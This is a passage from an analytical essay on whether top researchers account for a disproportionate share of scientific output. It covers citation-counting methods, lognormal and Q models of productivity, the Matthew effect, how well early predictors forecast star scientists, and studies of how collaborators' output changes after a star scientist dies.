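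Kladakis and colleagues chose full counts partly because CVs and Google Scholar profiles use them, so people judge each other's standing that way. That choice is sensible for a study of prestige, but riskier for a funder who wants to know what would happen if she hired someone, because she may credit one person with the work of nine coauthors.

Nielsen and Andersen used both full and fractional counting, and the top 1% increased their share of citations under each, so rising concentration is not just an artefact of full counting. But fractional counting can't fully correct for honorary authorship, the practice of listing someone as an author who contributed little or nothing, often the head of the laboratory. Suppose three junior researchers write 20 papers together and add their laboratory head to each one. Full counting gives all four people 20 papers, and fractional counting gives them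 five each, although the juniors did all the work. If the head has two other such groups, she gets 60 papers under full counting and 15 under fractional counting, three times as many as any of the juniors.

*Young Male and Female Scientists* cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues in which the 150,000 or so scientists who had published every year for 16 years, fewer than 1% of all scientists, were authors on 87.1% of papers with more than 1,000 citations. A paper counts toward that share if just one of its authors belongs to the group. Someone who publishes every year for 16 years is likely to run a laboratory or belong to a large collaboration, so it would be surprising if highly cited papers often lacked such a person. The figure is good evidence that these people are usually involved in important work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work they did.

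Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, tried to separate individuals from their teams using 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They followed people as they worked with different collaborators and estimated a citation index for each person. They then asked how the indices of a team's members combine to predict the impact of its work. Their formula allows any generalised average,

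M = ((a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the members' indices and the data determine ρ. With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ρ falls the lower indices matter more. Their estimates centred near ρ = −1, which is the harmonic average, so the weaker members predicted a team's impact better than the stronger ones did.

A team of two people with indices of 40 and 10 has an ordinary average of 25 but a harmonic average of 16. Doubling the stronger member's index to 80 raises the harmonic average only to 17.8, while doubling the weaker member's to 20 raises it to 26.7. Replacing a good researcher with a star would therefore do little for this team unless the other member improved as well. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that people tend to team up with others of similar impact, as one would expect if mismatched teams waste the stronger member's ability.

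People choose their collaborators, so these patterns don't prove that a weak colleague makes a project worse. An eminent professor may write her minor papers with students and her major ones with other professors. But if the harmonic average is roughly right, there is no clear answer to what fraction of a paper each author contributed, just as nobody can say what fraction of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Their work also gives some support to premise 2, because the index predicted the impact of papers outside the original data, and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences, better than existing measures did. Citations carry information about individuals, and accounting for co-authors extracts more of it than adding up totals does.

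### Harm and help that counts miss

Citation counts can't show that a paper did harm, because they never go below zero. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which the journal later retracted. Many papers cite it to reject it, and those citations still add to its total. A respected researcher's honest mistake can also do harm. If she persuades 50 people to spend two years on an approach that fails, the field loses up to 100 researcher-years, minus whatever it learned from the failure, while her citation count goes up with every paper those people write. Someone who talks them out of it in the first month may get no citations, because the papers that would have cited the criticism never appear.

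The heavy tail in citations may reflect a heavy tail in influence, some of it harmful. A funder who backs the most influential people would then increase both good and bad effects without necessarily improving the average result. This problem is probably small where experiments expose mistakes quickly, and larger where a bad idea can last for a decade.

Publication and citation counts also leave out help that never becomes a paper. A researcher may find the error in a colleague's proof, share code, write a careful referee's report, or tell a student which of two projects to drop. Colleagues who receive such help publish more and get the credit. The economist Alexander Oettl measured some of this help by counting how often other scientists thanked a person in their papers. Where most of this help goes unrecorded, someone with an average publication record could be among the most valuable people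 in a department, and ranking by citations would be a poor way to identify them.

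## Ability, luck and the prediction of top researchers

Premise 3 is true only if lasting differences between people cause the concentration of output and recruiters can see those differences before the output exists.

### Shockley's multiplying abilities

William Shockley, a physicist who managed researchers and shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak. According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he gathered figures from his own laboratory, other laboratories and university departments, and found that both publications and patents followed a lognormal distribution.

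Researchers' output can differ fifty-fold without a few people producing nearly all of it. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the researcher at the 97.5th percentile produces about 50 times as much as the one at the 2.5th, because they are 3.92 standard deviations apart in log output and e^3.92 is about 50. Yet the top 1% produce only about 9% of the total.

To explain the lognormal shape, Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires eight abilities: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If a researcher has some probability of succeeding at each of these, their publication rate is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

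Small advantages then compound. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight abilities produces 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much as the average researcher, and someone who is 20% better produces 4.3 times as much. But a researcher who is 50% better at seven of the abilities and a tenth as good as average at submitting papers produces only 1.7 times the average.

In this model, output is more concentrated when the abilities go together. Suppose the logarithm of each ability has a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a person one standard deviation above the mean is 22% better. If the eight abilities are independent, log output has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √8 ≈ 0.57, and the top 1% produce about 4% of the total. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, they produce about 9%. If each person is equally good at all eight, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the top 1% produce about 23%. Daniel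 and Todd note that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but persistence with a journal may have little to do with cognitive ability.

Shockley called this part of his paper "Speculations on the origin of the log-normal distribution". He also offered a different explanation, in which people differ slightly in how many ideas they can hold in mind at once. Five ideas give 26 combinations of two or more, and seven ideas give 120, so a small difference in capacity becomes a large difference in the number of possible discoveries. The physicist Clarence Zener (1968) set out a method for inferring the number of independent factors from the exact shape of a distribution of publications. The method gives a single answer if one assumes how each factor varies between people. In a typical distribution, over a third of the staff had published nothing in four years. Zener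 (1970) reported that the number of environmental factors can also be determined from Lotka's data, and that a power law fits the tail very well when success is measured by income.

Daniel and Todd cite an analysis of four data sets and a 2017 meta-analysis, both of which found that job performance is better modelled by adding traits such as intelligence and personality than by multiplying them. But they point out that this work mostly concerns typical jobs, and a research project has more stages at which it can fail completely.

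Shockley also argued that a laboratory should hire from the extreme top of the distribution, because the best researcher might cost 50% to 100% more than the average one and produce ten times as much. This works only if the manager can identify those people and if their output comes from them rather than from their circumstances. Shockley's list doesn't settle either question. The ability to work on a problem, for example, depends partly on having the money and equipment.

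### The Q model

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate scientists from their luck. In their model, the number of citations a paper by scientist i receives within ten years is

c = Qᵢ × p.

Qᵢ is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. The luck factor p is drawn separately for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 5 can expect twice as many citations per paper as one with a Q of 2.5, though any given paper by either may get many citations or few.

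Their main data came from more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept only the 2,887 scientists who had written at least ten papers over at least 20 years, with at least one paper in every five years. The main conclusions also held in six other fields, including chemistry, economics and neuroscience.

One study found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they wrote. Suppose a physicist writes 40 papers, 30 of them before she turns 45. The chance that she writes her most-cited paper before 45 is then 75%. If scientists tend to make their names young, the reason may be that they publish more at that age.

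The same structure makes it possible to estimate Q. Taking logarithms gives log c = log Q + log p. Averaged over many papers, the luck term approaches its mean, μ, which is the same for everyone, so

log Q ≈ (average of log c) − μ.

Sinatra and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92. Suppose a scientist's five papers have 2, 4, 5, 10 and 100 citations. The average natural logarithm is 2.12. Subtracting 0.92 leaves 1.20, so Q is e^1.20 ≈ 3.3, compared with about 2.5 for the median scientist in the sample. If the most cited paper had received 10 citations instead of 100, Q would be 2.1. For a scientist with 50 papers, the same change would lower Q by about 5%.

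Daniel and Todd calculated that, in the model, the top 1% of scientists by Q have 3.1% of the total Q, the top 1% by number of papers have 4.0% of the papers, and the luckiest 1% of papers have 8.7% of the luck. By the top-share formula, these shares imply a σ of about 0.46 for Q, 0.58 for the number of papers and 0.97 for luck. Luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the log citations of a single paper. Much of this luck averages out over a career. For a scientist with 28 papers, the median in the fitted model, the σ of average luck is only about 0.23.

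Daniel and Todd's figures suggest that total citations vary more because of the number of papers than because of Q, although they conclude that Q is the main cause. A career's citations are roughly the product of Q, the number of papers and average luck, so doubling the number of papers raises the total as much as doubling Q, and the number of papers varies more. If the three are independent, the number of papers accounts for over half of the variance in log total citations, Q for about a third and luck for about a tenth. Sinatra and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between Q and the number of papers.

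They also tested a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q, and it did not fit the data. So there are lasting differences between scientists in how many citations their papers attract. The causes of these differences are less clear. Q is often called ability, but it also reflects other lasting advantages that raise citation counts, such as working in a popular subfield or a famous laboratory.

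Another weakness is that the sample contains only people who kept publishing for decades, so it can't show whether those who left early had a low Q or just a few unlucky papers. Sinatra and colleagues also didn't compare the lognormal with other heavy-tailed distributions, which is why Daniel and Todd advise against using it to extrapolate to scientists more extreme than those in the data. Liu and colleagues (2018) questioned the claim that Q never changes. They found that scientists have hot streaks, short periods of unusually successful work, so the best and second-best papers of a career appear closer together than they would if Q were constant and luck independent. A hot streak is equally likely to start at any point in a career, so funders can't predict when one will begin.

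### Cumulative advantage

Q would also be constant if a scientist gained a lasting advantage before writing a first paper, for example by getting into a famous laboratory. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which he called the Matthew effect. Credit then brings grants, students and collaborators, which lead to more work and more credit.

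The Matthew effect makes premise 3 harder to test because early success would predict later success even if ability played no part. Suppose two equally able graduates apply for one fellowship and the committee, unable to choose between them, tosses a coin. The winner hires two assistants and publishes three times as much as the loser over the next ten years. Anyone who looked at their records would conclude that the committee had chosen well, but the other graduate would have done just as well with the fellowship.

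A test therefore needs people who were alike before one of them succeeded. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants for Dutch early-career grants whose review scores fell just above the funding threshold with those whose scores fell just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The two groups had nearly identical scores, so differences in ability can't explain much of the gap. Part of it arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

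This is strong evidence that early success brings more money, but it provides little evidence about discoveries because the outcome was funding. The comparison also covers only people near the threshold, so it would not detect a difference between an applicant whom every reviewer ranks first and one in the middle, which may be large.

Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tried to measure the effect of scientists' reputation separately from the quality of their work. They counted citations to papers that scientists had published before becoming investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position in biomedical research. The papers themselves hadn't changed, so any rise in their citations relative to closely matched papers was probably due to the scientist's new status. Citations did rise, but the effect was small and brief.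 It was larger when a paper's quality was more uncertain and when the scientist had been less eminent before the appointment.

These two results fit the Q model fairly well. If fame greatly increased the citations each paper received, Q should rise over a successful career, but it stays roughly constant. Grant money can raise the other factor, the number of papers, because it lets a scientist employ more people and put her name on more work. That factor accounts for over half of the variation in total citations, so cumulative advantage could cause much of the concentration even if it hardly affects how readers receive any one paper.

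Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, looked for signs of cumulative advantage in the distribution of grant totals among 524 American biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health and 1,323 computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation. They took a power law as a sign of runaway advantage, a lognormal as a sign that skill accumulates through repeated and reasonably fair competition, and a geometric distribution, which has a thinner tail, as a sign that outcomes are close to chance. The lognormal fitted best in both fields, and the power law failed their test. Among biologists whose first grants came in 1996–2000, when the institutes' budget roughly doubled, the geometric distribution fitted slightly better. They attribute this to grants being easier to win.

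But a lognormal distribution can arise without differences in skill. If all researchers were equally able, and the size of each one's grant portfolio grew or shrank by a random factor every year, the distribution would also approach a lognormal. The results are evidence against a system in which a few early winners take almost everything, but a funder can't use them to tell whether milder advantages reflect skill or luck.

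### How heavy the tail is

The value of a forecast that captured all the differences between people would depend on how large those differences are. Daniel and Todd's 2021 review collected estimates, from many kinds of work, of the share of output that comes from top performers.

| Output | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
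| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, authors with at least six | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, split between co-authors, among authors with roughly above-average citations | 51% | 26% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 34% | 7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 24% | 4% |

The top 1% account for from 4% to over 80% of the total, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because some come from observed data and others from fitted curves, and each covers a different group of people. Daniel and Todd noticed that tails tend to be heavier in more selected groups, which would explain why output is more concentrated among authors in *Nature* than among scientists with long careers. They suggest this is because early success has had more time to amplify differences among highly selected people, and because their work depends on more factors.

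The review's figures for ordinary jobs, such as cook and mail carrier, look twice as high as they should be. It puts the top 1% of workers in these jobs at 3.0% to 3.7% of output, close to the 4% it gives for scientific papers. But earlier researchers had fitted a normal distribution to these jobs, and the review gives the standard deviation of output in jobs like a cook's as about 32% of the mean. In a normal distribution the top 1% lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so they produce 1 + 2.67 × 0.32 ≈ 1.85 times the average, or 1.85% of the total. By this measure, scientific papers are more than twice as concentrated as output in ordinary jobs, and citations nearly four times.

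Some readers of the review objected to the term "heavy-tailed". Every lognormal distribution is mathematically heavy-tailed, however small its σ, but with σ = 0.3 the top 1% produce only about 2% of the total. In the right half of a normal curve, which is thin-tailed, they produce 3.6%. If output is the product of two factors that each vary as IQ scores do, the top 1% produce about 1.6%. One reader complained that people in effective altruism were arguing that output comes from multiplying several things, so it must be lognormal, so it must be heavy-tailed, so finding the top 1% must be very important. This reader would have preferred to drop the term. Daniel agreed with the mathematics but thought the term was still useful, since in practice people use it for data that plainly don't look like a bell curve. The review recommends asking how heavy the tail is, for instance by calculating the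 top share, instead of whether it is heavy.

### What predicts research success

The clearest case of a test that identifies future researchers early comes from mathematics. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé (2018), whose results Daniel and Todd report, followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations in mathematics. These percentages compound, so a contestant with a perfect score would be expected to receive about 3.4 times as many citations as one with 14 points. A gold medallist was roughly a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten best programmes.

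The relationship between Olympiad results and later success was almost as strong among contestants who competed in the same year and took their PhDs at the same university, so prize winners' admission to better universities explains little of it. The contest probably measures something that helps people do mathematics.

Even so, the forecasts are not very concentrated. If contestants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 4.5% increase in citations per point gives the forecasts a σ of about 0.44, and the 1% with the highest forecasts would account for about 3% of expected citations. Choosing the highest scorers would be well worth doing, but most future citations would go to other contestants. The score discriminates much more sharply for Fields Medals because they are much rarer.

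Other tests also help predict achievement among people who are already exceptional. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics at age 13. Those with higher scores were more likely to later have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same highest degree. Makel and colleagues (2016) found that people in the top 0.01% of ability had achieved at least as much by 40 as people in the top 1% had by 50. These results contradict the common idea that extra ability stops mattering beyond some level. In a smaller study of 568 biologists, chemists and physicists, those who scored higher on a measure of commitment to work tended to have more publications, and those who scored higher on a measure of originality tended to have more citations.

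A scientist's early papers are another possible predictor. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from the first six, ten or fifteen years of publications, and found that it predicted Nobel Prizes better than total citations or the h-index did. (An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a scientist's papers have at least 20 citations each.) The number of papers predicted the prizes barely better than chance. A long list of papers is therefore weak evidence that an applicant will win a Nobel Prize, even though the number of papers explains a large part of the variation in total citations.

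Q is hard to estimate early enough to guide hiring. The model counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on a researcher's first six years isn't available until year sixteen. Estimates from a few papers are also noisy. With five papers, average luck has a σ of about 0.43, nearly as large as the spread in Q between researchers (0.46). With 20 papers it falls to about 0.22, but few researchers have written that many when someone decides whether to hire them.

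The forecasts were also often wrong. Sinatra and colleagues used the first 20 papers of scientists who wrote more than 70 to predict their later h-index, and the forecast was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of them. Predicting an h-index is also easier than predicting new work, because old papers keep collecting citations even if their author does no more interesting work. Daniel and Todd think this problem is less serious over long periods, when new papers increasingly determine the index, and they take the success with Nobel Prizes as independent support.

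Psychologists have studied general mental ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, much more than these predictors. But they have studied it mostly in ordinary jobs, and they disagree about how well it predicts performance. A 2016 review put its correlation with job performance at 0.65. Two earlier reviews of broadly the same data estimated 0.51 and 0.22, because they corrected differently for unreliable measurements and for employers only seeing the results of people they hired.

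Judging a project may be easier than judging a person. Canada's Inventors Assistance Program rates inventions for a fee, and many inventors go ahead even after a poor rating, so it is possible to see when a poor rating was wrong. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, and none with the lowest rating did. But success here means passing some minimum standard, and predicting that is different from predicting which viable invention will be worth a thousand times as much as the others.

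### How much of the top share a forecast can capture

A correlation can be turned into an expected share of output. Suppose log output is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a predictor X, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a correlation of r with it. Among people with the same X, log output has a mean of μ + rσX and a variance of (1 − r²)σ². The mean of a lognormal distribution is e raised to its log mean plus half its log variance, so the best forecast for a person is

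E[Y | X] = exp(μ + rσX + (1 − r²)σ²/2).

Only the term rσX differs between people. The forecasts are therefore lognormal too, but with σ reduced to rσ, and the 1% of people whom the predictor ranks highest can expect to produce

Φ(rσ − 2.33)

of the total.

With σ = 1.5, the people who turn out to be the top 1% produce Φ(1.5 − 2.33), or about 20%, of all output. If a predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with log output, the 1% it ranks highest produce on average Φ(0.75 − 2.33), or about 6%. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations, including the highest and lowest estimates for mental ability and job performance. Those two estimates are only a rough guide, since they come from ordinary jobs and don't use log output. The smaller σ, 0.85, matches the citations of scientists with long careers.

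| Correlation r | Expected share of the top-ranked 1%, σ = 0.85 | Expected share of the top-ranked 1%, σ = 1.5 | Share of people needed for half the expected output, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 23% |
| 0.65 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 7% | 20% | 7% |

A funder using a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 should still prefer the top-ranked 1%, whose expected output is almost six times the average. But that group would include only about 13% of the eventual top 1%, who will produce 20% of the total. To secure half of the expected output, she would need to support the top 23% of candidates, compared with 7% if she could predict output perfectly.

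Choosing among candidates who have already passed a filter is harder. Suppose a PhD programme admits only people with high scores on the predictor, so its students' scores are half as spread out as the whole population's. If the scores still roughly follow a bell curve, rσ falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the best-ranked 1% of students would be expected to produce about 2.5% of the group's output. The predictor is just as valid as before, but the admissions committee has already used much of the information in it.

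The Q model gives a more realistic example. If the number of papers doesn't depend on Q, a funder who knew every scientist's exact Q, but nothing about how many papers each would write, could expect the top 1% by Q to receive about 3.1% of all citations. Daniel and Todd describe scientific achievement as heavy-tailed ex ante based on this model, but 3.1% is less than the top 1%'s share in the right half of a normal curve, which is 3.6%. If the funder could also forecast each scientist's number of papers perfectly, the figure would rise to between 5% and 6%. Both estimates cover only people who went on to have long careers. Differences among everyone who starts a PhD could be larger, and a predictor that identified who would leave research would capture some of those differences.

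Forecasts may be able to do better than this calculation implies. If early advantages compound more strongly for people who start with higher scores, modest differences in a predictor can lead to very unequal outcomes. In a lottery where the chance of winning rises with the square of the number of tickets, someone with three times as many tickets is nine times as likely to win. Daniel and Todd note that over half of British cabinet ministers and over two-thirds of senior judges went to Oxford or Cambridge. A forecaster could use this to predict who will hold power far better than chance. But the pattern may reflect whom the institutions let in more than who would do the work best, so a funder who copied it could reproduce the advantage without improving the work.

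In the 80,000 Hours summary, Todd guesses that future output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but usually less so than past output suggests. The calculation supports the second part of his guess whenever the predictor is imperfect, because rσ is then smaller than σ. Whether the remaining tail is heavy depends on r, which nobody has measured well for research careers from the point when funders choose people.

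### Predicting stars in AI research

*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) applied machine learning to the same problem, using 46,341 AI publications from 2000 to 2019. The study covered researchers who had at least one co-author and whose first paper in the data appeared between 2006 and 2010. It described the first five years of each career with measures such as the number of papers and citations, the diversity of co-authors and position in the co-authorship network. It defined a rising star as someone whose h-index grew over the next five years at a rate at least three standard deviations above the average.

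They trained four kinds of model on authors who started in 2006–2009 and tested the models on authors who started in 2010. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen future star above a randomly chosen other author 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An AUC of 0.75 is less useful for finding rare people than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 young researchers will become stars, and the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for stars and for others. If a funder sets a cutoff that 10% of the others pass, her shortlist will have about 105 people, of whom about seven are future stars. Stars are 3.5 times as common on the shortlist as in the whole group, but 93% of the people on it are not stars, and it misses 13 of the 20.

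Even that may overstate how well the model recognises talent. Most authors in the data published very little. In their first five years, the non-stars averaged 1.25 papers and 20 citations, while the future stars averaged 2.8 papers and 43 citations. The non-stars' h-index hardly grew after that. So the model may largely be separating people who stay in AI research from people who wrote one paper as students or came from another field. A funder choosing between two committed researchers would need it to make a harder distinction. The h-index also rises when old papers collect citations, so some of the growth the model predicted came from papers already published when it made the forecast.

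The features raise the problem of cumulative advantage again. Shirouyeh and colleagues found that future stars had more co-authors early on and worked with the same people more often. A talented student might attract good collaborators, or an ordinary student might join a productive group that adds everyone's name to its papers. The model would score both students highly, and both predictions would be correct if the group's success continued.

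## What happens to collaborators when a leading scientist dies or leaves

Premise 4 is that nobody else would soon have contributed what the top people did. Their contributions include help to colleagues that citation counts don't measure. Economists call one researcher's effect on the output of others a spillover. If spillovers are large, a field that loses a top researcher loses more than her citation record suggests.

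### Why stars have productive colleagues

Scientists who work with stars usually publish more than those who don't, but this is weak evidence of spillovers. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, points out that productive researchers tend to end up alongside one another. If one department hires only people who would publish five papers a year anywhere, and another hires only people who would publish two, members of the first will have better colleagues and longer publication lists even if they never speak to each other. Shared circumstances can also be mistaken for spillovers, as when a new laboratory raises the output of everyone who works in it.

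Eminent scientists often work with one another. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) lists 10,349 eminent life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Of the roughly 10,000 coauthors of such scientists that it studies, 28% were on the list themselves.

Removing stars at random and watching their colleagues would avoid the problem. Sudden deaths come close to this, because a heart attack doesn't depend on how well the victim's coauthors are about to do. Mass dismissals can serve the same purpose if the people who order them choose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the colleagues who stay.

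### Difference-in-differences

Even when a scientist dies suddenly, comparing colleagues' output before and after the death can mislead. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. He scored their coauthors' output by weighting each paper by its journal's impact factor, which is roughly how often other papers cite an average article there. Thirty-five of the immunologists were both highly productive and, by his measure, unusually helpful to others. Counting only papers written without the deceased scientist, the coauthors of these 35 scored 8.26 points a year before the death and 11.25 afterwards. Someone comparing only those two figures could wrongly conclude that losing a leading colleague helps a scientist's career.

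Scientists' output tends to grow anyway as their careers advance and journals print more papers, so Oettl matched each immunologist who died with another of similar age and record who did not, and followed the coauthors of both.

| Coauthors' yearly score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthors of those who died | 8.26 | 11.25 | +2.99 |
| Coauthors of their living matches | 8.26 | 13.94 | +5.68 |
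| Difference | 0 | −2.69 | **−2.69** |

Both groups improved, but the coauthors of scientists who died improved by 2.69 points less. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. These coauthors ended up about 19% below the level they would have reached if they had kept pace with the other group.

The method gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the death. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the death, and in Oettl's data they did. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the death. If it includes people who relied on the same scientist, the method underestimates the loss.

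### The sudden deaths of 112 life scientists

Azoulay and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010) counted scientists as eminent if they met any one of seven criteria, such as being among the top 5% for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), belonging to the National Academy of Sciences, or winning a prestigious early-career award. They found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. They excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. On average, the remaining 112 died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

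The study used a yearly census of American medical school faculty to identify 5,267 people who had written at least one paper with one of the 112 stars who died. The census covers only faculty, many of whom ran their own laboratories, so the study measures what stars do for their peers and leaves out current students and postdocs. Most of these ties were loose. Half of the collaborators had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper had appeared nine years before the star died.

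For 5,064 of the collaborators, Azoulay and colleagues found a match among people who had worked with an eminent scientist who lived. The two had to be similar in career age, in publications, in the number and recency of their joint papers with the star, and in how often others had cited the star. They then estimated each collaborator's expected output in a given year with the formula

E[output] = exp(β × D + age effect + year effect + pair effect).

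D is 0 until the star dies and 1 from the following year on. The pair effect controls for everything constant about a collaborator and a star, such as the collaborator's general ability. The age and year effects control for the usual changes over careers and decades, so β measures the remaining change after the death. The estimated β is −0.086, and since e^−0.086 is about 0.918, output fell by 8.2%.

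Part of that fall is the loss of papers the collaborators would have written with the star. When Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers without the star, output fell by 5.3%. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 4% to 13% for all papers and 1% to 10% for papers without the star. Output is measured in papers weighted by the journal's impact factor, so a landmark paper counts the same as a forgettable one in the same issue.

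Collaborators' output fell gradually, with the decline becoming statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and it had not recovered when the data ended. Grief would probably have made output drop at once and then recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators can keep working on a star's last ideas for a while, and that her absence may not hurt them until they next apply for a grant, since NIH grants run for three to five years.

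They also checked that their method doesn't produce declines where none exist. When they assigned invented death dates to the matched collaborators' living stars, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. The decline among bereaved collaborators also held when they removed pairs of bereaved and matched collaborators who were close to each other in the coauthor network.

### What the collaborators lost

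The fall in collaborators' output could come from losing the star's help on unfinished projects, her influence over money and jobs, or her ideas. If stars mainly steer grants towards their friends, a star's death moves money from one group to another, and science as a whole may lose little. The loss to science is real if stars mainly supply ideas.

Output fell slightly more for people who had worked closely or recently with the star than for those who had written one paper with her long ago, but the differences were small and statistically insignificant. They should have been much larger if unfinished projects were the main cause of the decline. People who had written ten or more papers with the star increased the work they did without her by about 6%, though this estimate is very uncertain. They seem to have found new partners, which made up for only part of what they had lost.

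Azoulay and colleagues tested the influence explanation by checking whether collaborators lost more if the star had sat on the NIH panels that review grant applications (or had coauthors who did), had linked many otherwise separate parts of the network of eminent scientists, or had trained them. None of these made a significant difference, which leaves the influence explanation with little support but doesn't rule it out. For example, an extra 11% loss among collaborators of the best-connected stars would still fall within the margin of error. The researchers also couldn't test whether stars had persuaded journal editors to accept their collaborators' papers.

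The results fit the explanation based on ideas better. Azoulay and colleagues measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the subject keywords on papers each had written without the other. The quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6.5% for everyone else. Those who had worked with especially highly cited stars lost about 11%, compared with 3% for the others. The amount of grant money the star had held made little difference, and working at the same institution as the star made none.

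These contrasts are only suggestive. The extra loss for similar topics is borderline significant at the 5% level, and the one for highly cited stars is significant only at the 10% level. Azoulay and colleagues tested about a dozen such contrasts, and three were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The average fall of 5% to 8% is better established than any explanation of it.

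### Helpful scientists and productive ones

Azoulay and colleagues guessed that the deaths of less eminent scientists would hurt collaborators less, but they couldn't check this with their sample. Oettl could, because he included immunologists of every level. He also sorted them by both productivity and helpfulness. He counted immunologists as highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5% of the field in a single year for both citations and papers weighted by journal, and as highly helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% in a single year for how often authors thanked them in the *Journal of Immunology*. He extracted these acknowledgements by computer from 50,541 articles.

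Oettl calls the 35 scientists who were both productive and helpful "all-stars". The sample also had 28 "mavens" (helpful but not highly productive), 17 "lone wolves" (productive but not especially helpful) and 69 who were neither. Lone wolves had published 59 papers on average, compared with 28 for mavens.

When someone who was neither productive nor helpful died, the quality-adjusted output of their coauthors did not change significantly. Relative to that baseline, output fell 16% for the coauthors of all-stars and 14% for the coauthors of mavens. It rose 8% for the coauthors of lone wolves, a difference that could easily be chance. Citations to the coauthors' later papers show the same pattern, falling 22% after the death of an all-star and 27% after the death of a maven.

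The raw number of papers that surviving coauthors published fell by about 12% after the death of a scientist who was neither productive nor helpful, and by a statistically similar amount after the deaths of the other types. Losing any coauthor seems to reduce how many papers a scientist writes, and losing a helpful one also reduces the quality of those papers.

Oettl also sorted the acknowledgements by the kind of help they mentioned. Coauthors' output fell by an extra 15% after the death of someone thanked for advice, discussion or criticism, and by an extra 10% after the death of someone thanked for supplying materials such as cells or antibodies. The deaths of people thanked for routine technical assistance made no significant difference, perhaps because a laboratory can hire someone else to do that work.

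Authors might also thank powerful people to win their favor. Oettl found almost the same results when he excluded anyone who had served on the journal's editorial board, and very similar ones when he ignored the coauthors' papers in that journal. If fame were the real cause, the deaths of lone wolves should also have hurt their coauthors, but they did not.

The average maven in Oettl's study had been thanked only about three times in the journal by the time of death, so one or two more or fewer thanks could have changed a scientist's category. Oettl also treats each pair of scientist and coauthor as independent evidence, although the average scientist in the sample had 64 coauthors, who may all have suffered from the same decline in their specialty. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for this, but Oettl did not, so the 17 lone wolves provide less information than their thousands of pairs suggest.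 The evidence that helpfulness matters is fairly good, but the claim that losing a productive and unhelpful scientist does no harm depends on very few deaths.

Helpful people may also change how others work together. *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties* (Samila, Oettl and Hasan, 2021) studied 11,084 pairs of immunologists who shared a third coauthor. If that person died and had not been helpful, the pair became 5 to 12 percentage points less likely to work together again than matched pairs whose third coauthor had lived. If the person had been helpful, the pair kept working together. The paper also found evidence that helpful scientists make their coauthors more helpful. Some of a helpful scientist's contribution may therefore outlast her, even though her coauthors' papers get worse.

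### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

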